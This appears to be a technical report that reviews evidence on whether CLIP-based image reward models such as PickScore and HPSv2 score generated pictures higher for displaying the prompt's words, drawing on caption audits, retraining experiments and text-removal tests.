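# Do CLIP-based image reward models favour images that display the words of the prompt?

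## How image reward models are built on CLIP, and what it means for them to read

A text-to-image generator can produce many different pictures from one written prompt by starting from different random noise. An image reward model takes the prompt and one of those pictures and returns a score, which is higher for a better picture. Developers use the score to pick the best of many candidates, to compare generators, and as the target when they train a generator further. Several widely used reward models are built on CLIP, a model for matching images with captions that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP responds to words printed in a picture as well as to the things the picture shows, so a picture might earn a higher score just by displaying words from its prompt.

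### The training loss

CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. The captions are whatever text accompanied a picture online, such as a description, a comment or a title.

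Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. Of the $N^2$ similarities in the batch, $N$ belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The loss, which training makes as small as it can, is

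$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a model that assigned equal probability to every option would have a loss of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,768), and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

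The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the captions' probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the weights of the two networks. It started at 0.07, and the developers capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. At that cap, a caption whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and one whose cosine is 0.05 higher is almost 150 times as probable.

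This formula does not depend on how the networks find the right caption. Suppose a batch contains forty photographs of shopfronts, and one is captioned "Rosa's Bakery, Leeds". The loaves in the window narrow the choice to perhaps five bakeries, and the name painted over the door identifies the right one. An image encoder can therefore lower the loss by mapping those painted letters close to the caption's vector, just as it can by recognising bread.

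The gradient of the loss pushes the model fairly strongly towards reading text in images. In the image-to-caption half, the derivative with respect to $s_{ij}$ is proportional to $p_{ij}$ for a wrong caption and to $p_{ii} - 1$ for the right one, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model assigns to caption $j$. Wrong captions with low probability therefore contribute little. The training signal comes mostly from near misses, here the captions of the other bakeries, and lettering is an easy way to tell those apart. Lettering only helps when the caption repeats words in the picture, but many web captions do.

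Radford and colleagues list OCR, the transcription of printed text, among the tasks that CLIP learned during this training, although nobody had set it as a task. They had also considered training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but dropped this objective because the model learned too slowly. Matching whole captions to images still gave CLIP some ability to read. The text encoder receives captions in lower case, so CLIP has to match a sign in capitals and the same sign in small letters to the same caption text.

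### From matching captions to scoring pictures

The similarity that CLIP computes in training also works as a score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it for judging machine-written captions, with the formula

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0),$$

where $c$ is the caption's vector and $v$ the image's. They never observed a negative cosine, and the values generally ran from about zero to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 merely stretches them to roughly the range from 0 to 1. People who evaluate image generators turn the procedure round: they hold the text fixed and compare pictures. Since the factor changes no ranking among positive cosines, the plain cosine does the same job, and "CLIP score" below means that cosine.

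A cosine with a single image vector cannot record where a match came from. As a rough sketch, suppose the image vector is the sum of a part $a$ due to the objects in the picture and a part $b$ due to the lettering, scaled to length 1. With the prompt's vector $t$, the score is

$$\frac{t\cdot a + t\cdot b}{\lVert a+b\rVert}.$$

A drawn cat and the written word "cat" both add to the same sum. Real encoders do not add up their inputs so neatly, but their last step is a dot product of this kind, and you cannot tell from a high value whether it came from the drawing or the word.

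The size of the lettering matters too. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. A generated image 1,024 pixels wide must be shrunk to fit, which reduces a letter 40 pixels tall to about 9 pixels. Small print is therefore mostly blurred before it reaches the encoder, though large lettering can plausibly still affect the score.

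The CLIP score is a weak guide to what people like. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users typed a prompt, received two pictures and chose one or declared a tie. On held-out choices, a large CLIP model agreed with the users 60.8% of the time, compared with 56.8% for random guessing under the same scoring of ties. PickScore, which keeps the CLIP architecture but is trained further on users' choices, reached 70.5%. Human annotators who had not written the prompts reached 68.0%.

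PickScore computes $s(x, y) = T \cdot (t_x \cdot u_y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a picture $y$, where $t_x$ and $u_y$ are the two unit vectors and $T$ is the learned multiplier, the $1/\tau$ of the original loss. From the scores of two pictures it derives the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2))}}.$$

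This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into ratings. Training moves the predicted probability towards 1 for the picture the user chose, or towards one half for a tie. If $T$ is 100, a picture whose cosine is 0.01 higher than the other's has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and one whose cosine is 0.02 higher has an 88% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so this loss can directly change a preference for displayed words only when the two pictures in a pair differ in the words they display.

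*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same pair of formulas for its scorer, HPSv2, and reports the cosine times 100 in its benchmark. On prompts for animation-style pictures, twenty generators scored between 23.34 and 28.24. Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 27.48 and version 1.4 scored 27.26, a difference in cosine of about 0.002. With gaps this small, even a small bonus for displaying the prompt's words could change the ranking.

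Small bonuses in a reward model's score matter more when the score is used to select images. Kirstain and colleagues generated a hundred images per prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore. In 71.3% of comparisons, human judges preferred it to the image that plain CLIP selected, so the procedure clearly works on average. But choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred images also favours those that benefit from quirks in the scoring, and training a generator to maximise the score searches for such images even more thoroughly.

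### Which scorers rest on CLIP

PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP models that start from the large ViT-H/14 model of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Wu and colleagues state that the model they started from for HPSv2 was pretrained on LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-caption pairs from the web. The evidence for PickScore is slightly less direct. Its paper gives the starting point as OpenCLIP's "CLIP-H", and the sample code in Hugging Face's *Model Card for PickScore v1* prepares inputs with the settings of the LAION-2B version of ViT-H/14, so PickScore probably started from that version.

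OpenCLIP also depends on OpenAI's original CLIP through its training data. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the image-caption pairs. If the original model gave high scores to pictures that display their captions, the filter would have tended to keep them, and models trained on LAION-2B would have learned from them.

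Fine-tuning on preferences is brief compared with pretraining. PickScore and HPSv2 were each trained for 4,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step, or about half a million comparisons each. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues updated only the last 20 of the 32 layers in OpenCLIP's image encoder and left the first 12 unchanged. When they froze all 32, the scorer still predicted 78.4% of the human choices in their test set, compared with 83.3% for the final version and 65.1% for the CLIP model before fine-tuning. CLIP's existing image features evidently contained much of what the scorer needed, so the pretrained model's tendencies can reasonably be expected to carry over unless the preference data counteract them. Whether the tendency to score images higher for displaying the prompt's words carries over has to be tested.

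ImageReward is often listed with CLIP-based reward models, but it is built on BLIP, another pretrained image-text model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, chose BLIP after training both versions on the same preference data. The BLIP version predicted 65.1% of choices correctly and the CLIP version 63.0%. ImageReward combines image and text features through cross-attention, which lets the processing of the text draw on individual parts of the image, instead of comparing two finished vectors. A small network then outputs one number $f(x, y)$. The training loss for a preferred picture $y_1$ and a rejected picture $y_2$ is $-\log \sigma(f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the preference probability again has the Bradley-Terry form. Because ImageReward has a different backbone, findings about how CLIP reads text in images are only suggestive for it.

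The LAION aesthetic predictor uses CLIP but does not receive the prompt, so it cannot favour images for displaying the prompt's words. It may still score images with lettering higher or lower in general. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* as a small feed-forward network on top of CLIP features, and Kirstain and colleagues specify the CLIP-L model. It was trained on human ratings of images.

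Newer scorers increasingly use vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as input. Hong and colleagues distinguish several designs. UnifiedReward outputs its score as text, LLaVA-Reward adds an output layer trained with the Bradley-Terry objective, and VQAScore uses the probability the model gives to a particular answer. HPSv3, the successor of HPSv2, also replaces CLIP with a vision-language model. These models can transcribe a sign and separately answer whether a cat is present, so they can be used to distinguish written text from depicted objects, but a single overall score may still conflate the two.

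| Scorer | Backbone | How the number arises | Uses the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | Cosine of image and text vectors | Yes |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | Scaled cosine | Yes |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | Scaled cosine | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, fine-tuned | Cross-attention, then a small network | Yes |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L image features | Small network on the image features | No |
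| UnifiedReward, LLaVA-Reward, VQAScore, HPSv3 | Vision-language models | Written score, extra output layer or answer probability | Yes |

### Requested, unrequested and garbled text

In this report, a scorer "reads" if changing only the letters in an image changes the score it gives. Whether this is desirable depends on the prompt.

The prompt "a shop door with a sign reading OPEN" includes requested text, so a picture whose sign reads OPEN deserves a higher score than the same picture with CLOSED or a blank board. Developers who care about requested text often add a dedicated check for it. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained generators against CLIP, PickScore and a later version of HPSv2, and separately against an OCR-based reward that verifies whether the rendered text matches the prompt. With the OCR-based reward, the text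 score of the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from nearly zero to 0.59. An OCR check covers only the wording, so something else has to confirm that the picture shows a shop door.

Suppose the prompt is "a cat on a windowsill" and the picture shows a bare windowsill with CAT painted on the wall beside it. Any credit for those letters is an error, because the prompt describes an animal and the picture contains none. In a milder case, the picture shows the cat but also has the unrequested word "cat" along the bottom edge, like a caption. The word should not raise the score here either, and many users would want it to lower the score. The milder case may well be the greater practical problem, because a generator can add a few letters without losing anything else that raises the score.

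It is fair for a reward model to credit words in an image if a faithful picture of the described scene would contain them, even if the prompt does not ask for writing. For example, an accurate picture of "a can of Coca-Cola" has the name on the can, and a film poster normally carries the title.

Text can be garbled in both situations. The shop sign might read OPNE, or show a row of strokes that resemble letters but spell nothing. If the prompt called for OPEN, such a sign should score below the correct one, though arguably above no sign at all. If the prompt called for no writing, the garbled text is just a flaw. A scorer that cannot distinguish OPNE from OPEN may be detecting fragments of the word, or merely the presence of a sign, and would do little to train a generator to spell properly. Preference data may contain few examples of this kind, since Wu and colleagues name logos and graphic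 design among the topics overlooked in their prompts.

Measuring this requires two comparisons, which can give opposite results. Let $x$ be a picture, $x_w$ the same picture with a prompt word written on it, and $x_{w'}$ the same picture with an unrelated word of similar length in the same place. For the prompt $p$, the difference $s(p, x_w) - s(p, x_{w'})$ shows whether the scorer distinguishes the prompt word from other writing. The difference $s(p, x_w) - s(p, x)$ shows whether adding the word raises the score. If a scorer penalises all writing but penalises prompt words less, the first difference is positive and the second is negative. Such a scorer can read, but a generator trained against it would gain nothing by writing the prompt word on that picture.

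## Audits of training captions and experiments that retrain CLIP on them

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports how often captions in LAION-2B, OpenCLIP's training data, repeat words that appear in their images. The researchers also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B to see which kinds of image-caption pairs teach a model to read.

### How often captions repeat the lettering

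The researchers ran a text-spotting model called DeepSolo on 1.99 billion images. It outlines each piece of lettering in an image and transcribes it. They then compared the set $R$ of transcribed words with the set $C$ of words in the caption:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}.$$

This is the share of the caption's words that also appear in the picture. A parrot caption is one whose overlap is above zero.

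Suppose a picture of a cake carries the words "Lemon Cake in 30 Minutes", and its caption is "Grandma's lemon cake recipe for beginners". Two of the caption's six words appear in the picture, ignoring capitals, so the overlap is one third. If DeepSolo misreads "Lemon" as "Lemom", the overlap drops to one sixth. To allow for such mistakes, the researchers also computed a fuzzy overlap based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. "Lemom" differs from "lemon" by one letter, so a fuzzy match would probably still count it.

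DeepSolo found text in 1.08 billion of the images, or 54.6%. In 664 million images, at least one transcribed word also occurred in the caption, which is 33% of all images and 61% of those with text. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words appeared in its image by exact matching and 30.5% by fuzzy matching. Exact matching probably underestimates the share because it misses words that DeepSolo misread, while fuzzy matching can pair different words with similar spellings. Words like "the" also count, so a single shared word is weak evidence that a caption copies the text in its image.

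The introduction to the first version of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* gives the share of captions with at least one such word as over 90%. This contradicts the paper's own table, which supports the 61% above, and only for images that contain text. The introduction to the later conference version gives over 60% and restricts the claim to those images.

The images with text include posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and slides. Many show products named after the words on them. For example, a mug printed with "Best Sheep Trainer Alive" has the caption "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". The researchers also sorted the images into 100 groups by appearance, and every group contained some text.

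Two smaller audits, both done by eye, found similar proportions. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, classified 500 image-caption pairs from LAION. In 20.7% of them, only the text in the image matched the caption, as with many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the depicted objects matched it, and 9.8% had unrelated text such as a website's name. So about half the images contained text, and in 40% the text was related to the caption, with a sampling error of about four percentage points. Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, estimated that up to about 30% of LAION's images display part of their caption.

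*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* also covers two other datasets. CC12M (Conceptual 12M) contains web images and captions selected by rules, without CLIP. MMC4 contains web documents, and its makers used CLIP to decide where to place each image in the text.

| Dataset | Images with text | Exact overlap, all images | Exact overlap, images with text | Fuzzy overlap, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
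| LAION-2B | 54.60% | 15.42% | 28.24% | 30.46% |
| CC12M | 37.06% | 6.21% | 16.75% | 15.94% |
| MMC4 | 50.20% | 2.88% | 5.75% | 15.70% |

The paper's tables for CC12M and MMC4 seem to have two rows swapped, and the figures above correct this. An image without text has no overlap, so the overall rate should equal the rate among images with text multiplied by the share of images with text. This holds for LAION-2B (28.24% of 54.60% is 15.42%), but it holds for CC12M and MMC4 only if the paper's labels for the last two columns above are swapped.

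MMC4 has nearly as many images containing text as LAION-2B, but the words in its images overlap much less with the accompanying text, partly because its texts are longer. A three-word sign can supply half of a six-word caption but only a tenth of a thirty-word passage, so the overlap is lower even if the sign is equally useful for finding the right text.

Newer datasets still contain many images with text in them, though the available counts do not measure how much of that text also appears in the captions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, used CLIP to sort the model's main image datasets by type and found that brand logos, book and magazine covers, and quotes or other text laid over pictures were overrepresented among the graphics.

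Some developers also replace web captions with new ones. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a recaptioned selection from LAION. The dataset's makers gave 39.1 million images an OCR score and divided them into ten bands. About 92% fell into the lowest band, with an average score of 0.01. The makers dropped the next five bands, mostly scribbles or very small text, and kept the top four, which held only about 4,000 images. The dataset therefore has very little large, clear lettering, though this score is not directly comparable with DeepSolo's yes-or-no count. Recaptioning could increase or reduce the overlap between captions and the words shown in images, because a captioning model may transcribe a sign or ignore it.

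### The filter that OpenAI's CLIP applied

LAION's makers selected LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B, from a pool of 50 billion image-text pairs, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). They scored each pair with OpenAI's CLIP and kept English pairs only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.28. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for filtering web data, applied the same cosine and language filters to its own pool of 128 million pairs and kept about 13 million.

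A filter this strict can change the make-up of a dataset considerably. Let $q$ be the share of raw pairs whose picture displays caption words, and suppose the filter is $k$ times as likely to keep such a pair as any other. Their share after filtering is

$$\frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}.$$

If $q$ is 20% and $k$ is 2, the share rises to 33%, which matches the share of parrot captions in LAION-2B. These values are only illustrative, because the audit covered pairs that had already passed the filter. But $k$ is very likely above 1, because OpenAI's CLIP gives web images that contain text lower scores once the text is removed. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced the dataset, warned that selecting pairs by cosine similarity might exacerbate CLIP's existing biases.

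Comparing LAION-2B with CC12M gives a rough idea of how much of the overlap between captions and lettering the CLIP filter explains. CC12M was selected without CLIP, yet 37% of its images contain text and 6.2% of its caption words appear in the images, so web captions repeat lettering even without the filter. LAION-2B's overlap is 2.5 times as high. The filter may well account for much of this difference, but the two datasets also used different rules for choosing captions, so you can't attribute all of it to CLIP.

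Making the CLIP threshold stricter does not solve the problem and may worsen it. Radenovic and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.35, which left 440 million of 1.98 billion pairs. They tested models on ImageNet, a standard test in which the model compares each picture with the names of 1,000 categories as if they were captions. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pairs recognised 52.5% of the pictures, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on all the pairs. Each model processed 4 billion samples, so the stricter filter meant fewer different pairs and more repetition, which could explain some of the loss.

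To get round this, Maini and colleagues covered the lettering before scoring. Their method, T-MARS, detects text regions, fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels and computes the CLIP score of the result. It then discards the lower-scoring half of the pairs and keeps the rest, with their original pictures, for training. On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 image encoder from 26.3% to 32.5%. Discarding half by the ordinary CLIP score lowered it slightly, to 25.7%. Both filters kept half the pool, so the number of different pairs cannot explain the gap. In the hand-classified sample, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched the caption, but also 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the objects matched it.

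*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) proposes the even simpler change of mirroring each picture before scoring it. OpenAI did not train CLIP on mirrored images, so CLIP is much worse at reading reversed letters, while a mirrored dog still looks like a dog. The researchers found this score more selective than the ordinary one for filtering.

### Training new models on selected pairs

An audit can show that reading the text in images would help a model match them to their captions, but researchers have to train a model to find out what it learns. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* trained models on subsets of 3 million and 12 million LAION pairs, with the same settings for every subset of a given size. The researchers trained two kinds of image encoder on each subset, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B). They measured recognition on ImageNet and 37 other tasks. To test reading,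 they drew single words on blank backgrounds and computed the cosine similarity between each image and the same word given as text.

The subsets differed in three ways. Some contained only images with text or only images without it. Others contained only images with text but had different levels of overlap with the caption. The last group was selected by how far the score from OpenAI's CLIP fell when the researchers painted out all the text. These are the ImageNet results for 3 million pairs:

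| Training subset | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| No text in any image | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Text in every image, no overlap with captions | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Overlap of at least 30% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Every caption word in the image | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Score falls by at least 0.1 without the text | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Score falls by at least 0.3 without the text | 0.9% | 0.6% |

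The model trained only on lettered images recognised far fewer objects than the one trained on a random sample, but scored higher on the word test. The results were similar with 12 million pairs, where removing all lettered images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.0% to 40.9% and training only on lettered images reduced it to 12.9%.

The fourth row suggests that the captions are the cause. Every image in that subset contains text, but none of the detected words appear in the image's caption, and accuracy is close to that of the random sample. Text in the images therefore does little damage by itself. Models become worse at recognising objects when the captions repeat the words shown in the images, presumably because the models can then match images to captions by reading alone.

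Caption length complicates the comparison between levels of overlap. Selecting for high overlap also selects short captions, because a two-word caption is much more likely than a twenty-word one to appear in full on a picture. The researchers suggest that this is why raising the overlap further did not strengthen CLIP's reading of text. Short captions also contain less information about objects, so part of the fall in ImageNet accuracy may come from caption length. The high-overlap subsets probably also contain more book covers and fewer pictures of animals.

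Selecting pairs by the fall in CLIP score produced models that were better at reading text in images than selecting by overlap did. The results also showed that CLIP score is a poor guide to the quality of training data. Pairs whose score did not depend on the text in the image had an average CLIP score of 0.319, and a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 18.1% accuracy. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a higher average, 0.376, but the model trained on them reached only 0.9%.

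The researchers repeated the first comparison on CC12M. For ResNet-50, the average cosine on the word test was 0.186 after training on a random sample, 0.121 after training without images that contain text, and 0.220 after training only on images that contain text. So a model learns some reading from captions that CLIP did not select. ImageNet accuracy fell from 20.5% to 16.1% when every image had text, a much smaller drop than with LAION. This fits the audit, since CC12M's captions repeat the text in the images less often.

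Larger experiments support the result for object recognition. Radenovic and colleagues removed an image-caption pair if a text spotter was at least 80% confident that it had found text in the image and at least five characters of that text matched the caption. Applied to a dataset already filtered for informative captions, this rule cut 642 million pairs to 438 million and raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.7% to 61.5%. Maini and colleagues made artificial pairs by writing a caption on an unrelated picture, and found that adding these to a training set reduced accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled pictures. Writing the caption on a picture that already matched it made almost no difference. This experiment tested only object recognition, so a model could still learn to read from such pairs.

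Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested reliance on lettering more directly. They used 1.1 billion image-caption pairs from public and internal sources, excluding LAION, and about 40% of the images contained text. They trained one model on all the pairs, one on the 0.7 billion without text in the image, one on a random 0.7 billion, and one on all the pairs with the text in the images blurred until people could not read it. Each model processed about 11 billion samples during training.

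The training loss is consistent with CLIP using text in images to match them to captions. For both models trained on unaltered data, the loss was lower on batches from the full dataset than on batches whose images contained no text. The text-free batches had the lower loss for the models trained on filtered or blurred images.

Cao and colleagues then tested the models with a typographic attack, writing a wrong category name on each ImageNet test picture. Their unfiltered baseline fell from 68.7% accuracy to 35.7%, while the model trained without lettered images fell only from 70.8% to 68.8%. The model trained on the random sample of 0.7 billion pairs scored 68.2% on ordinary pictures, so the smaller dataset does not explain the filtered model's improvement there. Blurring the text in the training images changes its legibility but keeps the same captions and subjects. The model trained on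 the blurred images was less vulnerable to the attack than the baseline, but still clearly more vulnerable than the filtered model. Legible lettering in the training pictures therefore has an effect separate from that of the kinds of picture it usually appears in.

### What BLIP and image-only encoders learn

ImageReward is built on BLIP, which also learns to read text from images that contain it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports pretraining BLIP on the same kinds of 3-million-pair subset and then fine-tuning it for several tasks. TextVQA contains questions about text in images, and TextCaps tests captions that have to mention such text. VQAv2 and COCO use ordinary photographs. The captioning scores below measure agreement with captions written by people.

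| Task | Random sample | Text in every image | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, questions | 15.4 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| TextCaps, captioning | 53.7 | 92.1 | 41.5 |
| VQAv2, questions | 71.1 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| COCO, captioning | 115.6 | 108.9 | 116.2 |

Training on images that contain text improved performance on both reading tasks and slightly harmed it on the other two. Selecting more strictly for such images eventually stopped helping. TextVQA accuracy was 21.1% after BLIP trained on pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.2 with the text removed, but 18.4% with a cutoff of 0.3. BLIP found the right COCO photograph for a caption 48.9% of the time after training on a random sample, but 26.6% of the time with the 0.3 cutoff. ImageReward's use of BLIP instead of CLIP therefore does not guarantee that it ignores words in a picture.

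An image encoder can learn features that are useful for reading without any captions, so parrot captions are not the only way it can come to represent letters. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained encoders with up to 7 billion parameters on two billion web images alone, then connected them to a language model that answered questions. After seeing 8 billion samples, the largest encoder matched a CLIP encoder of the same size on questions about text and charts. Training on a higher proportion of images that contain text improved these results further. But an encoder trained without captions has no text vectors to compare its image vectors with, so it cannot score a picture higher for showing the word "cat" when the prompt is "cat".

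### A CLIP model trained without lettered images

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* also trained a larger model on LAION images without detected text. It used the 107 million pairs that remained after removing duplicates and keeping only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score above 0.45. It compared this model with four others, including two trained on DataComp pools not filtered with CLIP. The third column gives the average cosine between an image of a single word and the same word as text.

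| Model | Training pairs | Cosine for displayed words | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free model | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| DataComp medium, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| DataComp large, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |

The text-free model has by far the lowest cosine for displayed words, at 0.163. Weak training is unlikely to explain this, since the medium DataComp model is much worse at recognising objects and still has a cosine of 0.268. However, the average cosine is an imperfect measure of reading, because cosines for unrelated images and texts differ between models and the table has no comparison with a wrong word. The text-free model might still be able to read a little, perhaps because of lettering that DeepSolo missed, or its cosine might be close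 to 0.163 for any word.

The large DataComp model is further evidence that a model can learn to read text in images without the 0.28 filter. It learned from unfiltered web pairs, and its cosine for displayed words is higher than that of OpenAI's CLIP. The filter may explain why OpenCLIP's cosine is higher still, but OpenCLIP also had more training data.

The text-free model's ImageNet accuracy is 10.7 percentage points below that of OpenAI's CLIP and 14 points below OpenCLIP's. The gap is probably due to its smaller dataset rather than the removal of lettered images. It was trained on about a quarter as many pairs as OpenAI's CLIP and a twentieth as many as OpenCLIP, and when the number of pairs was equal, at 3 and 12 million, removing lettered images improved accuracy. Training a model on 107 million pairs chosen in the same way, but with lettered images included, would show whether removing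 them contributed to the gap.

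## Editing the text in an image and measuring the change in CLIP score

If CLIP reads the text in an image, changing only that text should change its score. Researchers have painted words out of web images, drawn single words on blank backgrounds, put a wrong word next to an object and scrambled the labels in generated figures. The score changed substantially in each case, but only some of the edited images resemble those a reward model has to score.

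### How well CLIP reads

Radford and colleagues tested the original CLIP zero-shot on pictures of text, meaning they didn't train it for the task. As on ImageNet, CLIP chose the best-matching caption from a list, so it didn't have to transcribe the text.

| Pictures | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single words cropped from photographs (IIIT5K) | Pick the word | 90.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Pick the digit | 88.4% |
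| House numbers in street photographs (SVHN) | Pick the number | 51.0% |
| Film-review sentences drawn as images (Rendered SST-2) | Positive or negative? | 67.9% |

CLIP is good at recognising single words and much worse at house numbers. Its 88.4% accuracy on handwritten digits is also poor, since a very simple classifier, logistic regression on the raw pixels, does better.

The sentence test requires more than reading, because the model also has to connect "dreary" with a negative review. Random guessing would get about half the sentences right, so 67.9% is a modest result. Radford and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors for the same sentences, and it reached 80.5%. The vectors evidently contain more information about the sentences than a comparison with two captions reveals. A classifier given each sentence's words without their order reaches about 80%,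 so CLIP may be registering which words are present and little about how they fit together.

An encoder can score a picture higher for displaying a prompt word just by matching the written word to the same word in the prompt. This is similar to the first task in the table, where CLIP did best.

### Painting the words out

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* tests how removing text from LAION-2B images changes their CLIP scores. The researchers used a text spotter to outline the text in each image, then filled in the outlined areas from the surrounding pixels. In one version they removed all the text, and in another only the words that also appear in the caption. They then scored the edited images against the unchanged captions with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32.

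Painting over part of an image can lower its score even if that part contains no text, because it may hide an object or leave a smear. To control for this, the researchers painted over areas shaped like the text outlines from other images.

| Pictures | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No text to begin with | 0.3223 |
| With text, unedited | 0.3358 |
| Caption words painted out | 0.2993 |
| Control for caption words | 0.3341 |
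| All text painted out | 0.2974 |
| Control for all text | 0.3260 |

Removing the caption's words lowered the mean CLIP score by 0.0365, compared with only 0.0017 for the control, so damage from the painting explains very little of the drop. With the temperature multiplier at its cap, a difference of 0.0365 makes one caption about 38 times as probable as another.

Removing the remaining lettering as well lowered the CLIP score by only another 0.0019, although it meant painting over more of the picture. Almost all of the lettering's contribution to the score therefore came from words that also appear in the caption.

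The control is imperfect because an outline borrowed from another image may land on empty sky, whereas real lettering tends to be on a book cover or a product label, whose design also helps to identify the picture. Replacing each word with a different word in the same place would have been a cleaner test.

A lower score after the text is removed may also be correct. Without its lettering, the mug from the audit fits the caption "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug" less well. The removal test is good evidence that CLIP recognises text in images, but it can't show how much of the score added by that text is undeserved.

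The filtering of LAION-2B can also exaggerate the drop, since every pair had already passed the 0.28 filter computed with OpenAI's CLIP. Suppose two pictures would each score 0.26 without their lettering, and the lettering raises one score by 0.04 and lowers the other by 0.04, so its average effect is zero. The filter keeps only the first picture, at 0.30, and removing that picture's lettering lowers its score by 0.04. The random control does not correct for this, because it uses the same surviving pictures and mostly leaves their lettering in place.

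CC12M allows a rough check of the filter's effect, since its makers selected the pairs without CLIP. The mean score across the dataset fell from 0.3021 to 0.2892 when the researchers painted out the caption's words, and to 0.2912 when they painted out all text. Only 37% of CC12M's images contain text. If the other images kept their scores, the average drop among images with text was about 0.035 for caption words and 0.029 for all text, not far below the LAION-2B figures. The filter would then explain only a small part of the effect. This estimate is shaky because the researchers report no random control for CC12M, and a drop this large is surprising in a dataset whose captions repeat the text in their images much less often.

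Some pictures scored higher after their text was removed. The paper's examples include a bag with the name "EMILY" on it and a picture with a watermark, where the text had little to do with the caption. The researchers found enough such pictures to assemble a training set of 12 million. So text does not always raise a picture's CLIP score, and unrelated words can lower it.

### Single words on blank backgrounds

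The researchers also used the word test from their retraining experiments to compare OpenCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP. OpenCLIP may have memorised some pictures from LAION-2B, so testing both models on newly drawn images made the comparison fairer. They collected the 400,000 most frequent words from LAION-2B's captions, and made a second list of words that appeared in both a caption and its image. They drew each word in four combinations of black, white and grey.

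OpenCLIP had the higher average cosine and also scored higher when the researchers grouped the words by frequency. Both models gave higher scores to the words that captions share with images than to caption words in general. You would expect this if the models had learned to read from parrot captions, but brand names and book titles may also be easier to recognise than other words.

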